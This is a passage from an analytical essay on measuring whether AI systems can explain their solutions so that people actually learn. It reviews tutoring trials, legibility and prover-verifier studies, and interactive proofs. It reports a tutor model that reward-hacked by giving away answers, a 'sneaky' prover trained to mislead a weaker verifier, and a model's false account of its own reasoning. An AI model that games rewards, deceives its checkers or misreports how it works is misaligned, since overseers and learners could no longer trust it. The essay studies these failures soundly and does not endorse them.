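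A tutor can also raise a pupil's score by giving away the answer. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) tried to prevent this in *The Assistance Dilemma*, where they trained AI tutors on a student simulated by another language model. After discussing a maths problem with the tutor, the student tried a variant with different numbers or a different story. It could see its own messages from the conversation but not the tutor's. Even so, a tutor rewarded only for the student's improvement gave away the solution in 61% of conversations. Giving away the solution neither raised nor lowered the reward, so training didn't stop the tutor from doing it.

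Revealing the solution is a bigger problem for tutoring than for the definition, because someone who explains a solution is supposed to reveal it. The examiner only has to make sure that recipients can't solve the next problem by copying.

### Planning with a model, then working alone

*When Models Know More Than They Can Explain* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study to this design. Its 118 participants discussed with a language model how to solve a problem, then had to carry out a solution without it. A model that worked out the whole solution itself but left its partner confused would therefore be little help.

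Models with better benchmark results generally led to better results for people, but for some models, benchmark rank was a poor predictor of how well people did afterwards. Shi and colleagues conclude that knowledge transfer is a distinct ability, which developers would have to train for separately. If so, a ranking based only on solving would misplace some systems.

The study has two weaknesses as a test of explaining. Participants carried out the solution they had just planned, so some could have succeeded by remembering the plan without knowing why it worked. The 118 participants were also divided among several models, so each model had few, and some of the exceptions may be due to chance.

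Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) did something similar with machines as recipients in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. They gave weaker models increasingly long portions of the written reasoning of 12 models and recorded how often the weaker models reached the right answer. GPT-OSS-120B solved the most problems (81%), but its reasoning ranked 11th out of 12 for helping the weaker models. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third at solving problems and first at helping.

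Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and helpfulness. The correlation between the 12 models' overall ranks is only about −0.17, which is hard to distinguish from zero with so few models. The study therefore shows that a very good solver can be bad at helping, but it doesn't establish that better solvers are worse at it. It also used reasoning that wasn't written for a reader, and the weaker models had to finish the same problem rather than solve a new one.

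### Which exam questions do people find hard?

Knowing where a listener is likely to get stuck helps you explain something well. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to estimate the difficulty of 4,183 exam questions. They gave the models the correct answers, so the models didn't have to solve anything, and compared the estimates with difficulty ratings based on real test-takers' results. In the table, 1 would mean that a model put the questions in the same order of difficulty as those ratings, and 0 would mean no relationship.

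| | Medical licensing | English reading | SAT reading and writing | SAT maths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| All 21 models | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

GPT-5 was better at solving problems but worse at judging their difficulty. The models easily answered many questions that people often got wrong, a pattern the researchers call the curse of knowledge. Asking a model to answer as a weak student didn't help much, because it usually still answered correctly. Averaging the estimates a model made in different roles raised the overall figure from 0.28 to 0.35. The Decoder's *The "curse of knowledge" means smarter AI models don't understand where human learners struggle* reports that even combining the 14 best models raised it only to about 0.66.

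These results matter most for explanations written for strangers, because in a conversation an explainer can find out what a listener doesn't understand by asking. It is also unclear how bad 0.28 is, since the comparison was with students' results, not with teachers' guesses about them.

### What the tutoring trials measure

Much larger trials of AI tutoring also measure what recipients gain. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group could use AI. All the students then immediately took a test without AI. The AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other students, who got 56.3% of the questions right. A week later the lead was 3.9 points, small enough that it could be chance (p =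 0.068).

Students who used the AI mainly to explain things seemed to keep their advantage, while those who had it write for them lost theirs. This is weak evidence, because the students chose how to use the AI and only 9% of users had it write for them. Contractor and Reyes also review six experiments that steered some learners, chosen at random, towards working with the AI instead of having it do the work for them, for example by making it withhold answers. Steering raised later test scores in four of the experiments.

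Across 14 other studies, they find an average gain from AI of 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a bigger effect from a larger trial, with 7,200 students. Lecturers designed AI tools for their own classes, and the researchers randomly chose which classes got them immediately and which waited a term. The tools raised scores in exams without AI by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations, depending on the analysis. But they included practice questions and role-play as well as explanations, and when asked what they valued most, students most often mentioned practice and exam preparation.

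In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025) compared AI with human tutors among 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Pupils with the AI tutor did at least as well on every measure of learning as those with human tutors. However, human tutors checked each of the AI's messages before sending it, and changed about a quarter of them by more than a character or two.

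These trials show that AI systems can help people learn, but they don't test the definition. The systems were teaching material that people already understood, and they could draw on explanations people had written. The definition requires a system to explain its own solutions, so the test needs new problems.

### Convinced but no wiser

It would be much cheaper to ask recipients whether an explanation had convinced them, but that would measure justification. Computer scientists have shown how far the two can come apart. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover, who may be lying, tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a statement is true. The verifier asks questions, often choosing them at random so that the prover can't prepare. The procedure must have two properties:

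- **Completeness:** an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement.
- **Soundness:** no prover can convince the verifier of a false statement, except with a small probability.

A zero-knowledge proof teaches the verifier nothing except that the statement is true. Suppose Victor is colour-blind and has two balls that look the same to him. Peggy wants to convince him that they are different colours. Victor holds one in each hand and shows them to her. He then puts his hands behind his back, secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the balls, and shows them again. Peggy says whether he swapped them.

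If the colours differ, Peggy is right every time. If the balls are identical, she can only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row is $(1/2)^{20}$, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Victor has excellent reason to believe her. But he still doesn't know which ball is red, and he couldn't tell whether two new balls differed in colour. Peggy can solve the problem and has justified her answer almost perfectly, but her knowledge transfer is zero.

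Victor's confidence depends on his following the procedure correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that most work on checking AI answers either uses the checking to train a model or assumes the checker makes no mistakes. But people make mistakes when they check a long argument, and a persuasive system could exploit those mistakes.

### Training a model to satisfy a weaker checker

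*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI researchers used a prover and a verifier to train language models. They first rewarded a model only for correct answers to school maths problems. It became much more accurate, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

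The researchers then trained a much smaller model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They rewarded the larger model, the prover, for convincing the verifier, using correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role. After each round, they trained a new verifier on examples that included the latest misleading solutions, so the verifiers became harder to fool.

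People also got faster and more accurate at checking the helpful solutions, although the prover's rewards used no human judgments. They got worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, but the researchers warn that this part of the human study may have been flawed. The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a drop in accuracy the researchers call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

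These experiments are about justification too. The human checkers decided whether a solution was right, but nobody tested whether they could then solve another problem. Kirchner and colleagues draw a similar distinction between checking a solution and giving an account of how the model reasoned.

Kim and Lee avoided the loss of accuracy by splitting the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution so that it is easier to check. The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and the rewritten solutions were right on 56.9%. A single model trained by a method like the 2024 one got 22.3%. Kim and Lee didn't test the rewritten solutions on people. The second model also has to keep only the solver's answer, not its reasoning, so the rewritten solution may not accurately describe how the solver worked.

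Other researchers now train models on a task closer to teaching. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025), a model earns more reward if its explanation raises the probability that a student model assigns to the correct solution. Macina and colleagues go further by requiring the student to solve a different problem.

### Two systems and two rankings

Even with perfect measurements, someone has to decide how to combine the two halves. Suppose system A solves 95% of the problems, and its explanations raise the recipients' success rate on related problems from 20% to 30%. System B solves 55% and raises it from 20% to 60%. To simplify the example, 20% is also what recipients score after studying alone. One common way to measure the gain is as a share of the possible gain:

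$$g=\frac{\text{after}-\text{before}}{1-\text{before}}$$

This gives 0.10/0.80 = 0.125 for A and 0.40/0.80 = 0.5 for B.

| | Solved | Share of possible gain | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.95 | 0.125 | 0.538 | 0.119 |
| System B | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.275 |

A ranks first if we average the solving and explaining scores, but B ranks first if we multiply them. A also loses its lead in the average if we lower the weight on solving from 50% to below about 48%.

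Averaging the two scores lets a system make up for bad explanations by solving more problems, as a performance definition would. A system that solved everything and explained nothing would score 0.5. Multiplying the scores would give it zero, which fits the strict reading that general intelligence requires both abilities. The highest-grade reading needs neither calculation. Any system that passed a minimum for both solving and explaining could get the top grade, so system A might miss it despite solving far more problems than system B.

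If recipients study only the problems that the system solved, and would learn nothing from its failures, then multiplying the solve rate by their average gain gives the gain they can expect from a problem picked at random. If they also study its failed attempts, their average gain already reflects those failures, so multiplying by the solve rate counts them twice.

If scores are shares of the possible gain, a rise from 90% to 95% counts as much as B's rise from 20% to 60%, because each is half the possible gain. A fall from 90% to 80% would count as −1, so Macina and colleagues use the plain difference when a student gets worse, which makes that fall −0.1.

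It is probably best to publish both the solving and explaining scores for each kind of problem. B's average gain of 0.5 could come from recipients learning everything in half the subjects and nothing in the rest, which would be poor evidence of generality.

### Choosing the recipients

The same explanation can be useless to a beginner, ideal for a student and too obvious for an expert. Researchers taught the concepts they extracted from AlphaZero, for example, to some of the best chess players in the world. A gain therefore depends on both the system and its audience, and two systems can be compared only if their audiences are similar. An examiner could use several fixed groups, such as schoolchildren, undergraduates and specialists, and report the results for each.

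Human recipients are also expensive because a study can need many of them. If each person answers one question, a study needs roughly 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting A's improvement from 20% to 30% at the usual significance level. Detecting B's improvement takes only about 20 per group. Asking each person several questions reduces these numbers, but someone who has read one system's explanation is no longer a beginner when the next system is tested.

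An examiner can reuse a language model as a recipient by starting it afresh each time. Machine recipients may also give fairly consistent results. Roytburg and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.90 between the rankings from two different weak models, but that may only show that the two models resemble each other. In the study of exam questions, models agreed with one another about difficulty more than they agreed with people. If examiners mostly use machine recipients, they should regularly check the results on people.

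An explanation may also fail because of the recipient. In the tests of AI pairs on mazes, some models accepted proposals without checking them, and a recipient like that could fail to learn from a good explanation. Giving every system the same recipients makes the comparison fairer, but a system would still score badly if none of the recipients could learn.

### Feeling that you understand

Measuring whether an explanation worked requires testing the recipients, because they can misjudge how much they learned. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026), 85 participants studied a concept and solved a logic puzzle with different kinds of AI help. People with a standard chatbot felt they understood a lot but learned the least, while people who got guided hints learned the most. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, students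 with AI made the opposite error, doing better on the test but not rating their own knowledge any higher.

Explanations can also make people trust a system without helping them judge it. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that when an AI explained its predictions, people relied on them more and were less selective about when to follow them, but their decisions were no more accurate on average.

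To test whether a system teaches people or only persuades them, an examiner could include some wrong solutions with confident explanations, as the sneaky prover did. Recipients who understood the correct explanations should notice at least some of the errors. If they accept everything, the system probably persuaded them without teaching them much.

None of this would show whether an explanation is faithful to how the system solved the problem. Claude's false account of how it adds would get full marks. Testers could check faithfulness by asking recipients to predict the system's answers to new problems, including its mistakes. A faithful explanation should improve those predictions, whereas a helpful but false one might only help recipients find the right answers.

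### When nobody can follow the solution

Some solutions may be too difficult for any person to understand. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) argues that a machine that truly understands something should always be able to pass that understanding on, even if the subject is far beyond what experts know today. It proposes a test in which a machine teaches a scientific theory to a student, and a referee then questions both separately. If the referee can't tell their explanations apart in quality, the machine counts as having scientific understanding.

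That seems too optimistic if it means passing it on to people. Ai and Muggleton (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, taught people simple games using machine-learned rules. The rules helped when they fell within a "cognitive window", meaning roughly that they weren't too complex for people to use. When the rules fell outside it, people did significantly worse than those who had no help. A better explainer might have found simpler rules, but simpler rules may not always exist.

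A long solution can still be explained, as with the Tower of Hanoi. People can also follow the strategy of the four-colour proof and leave its many cases to the computer. An examiner could test whether people given the explanation can use the strategy on a related problem, and give credit for explaining the strategy.

Solutions that depend on too many unfamiliar ideas are harder to explain. The system could explain them to a slightly weaker AI, which would explain them to a weaker one, and so on until people could follow. Testing each learner would show where the explanations failed. If people never came to understand a solution, they could use a formal check or an interactive proof to establish that it was right, and give the system credit for solving the problem.

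The explanation score for that problem should then be left blank, not set to zero, because the recipients' limits may have caused the failure. If the system explained the solutions to easier problems well, that would show it can explain, but not that it can explain its hardest solutions.
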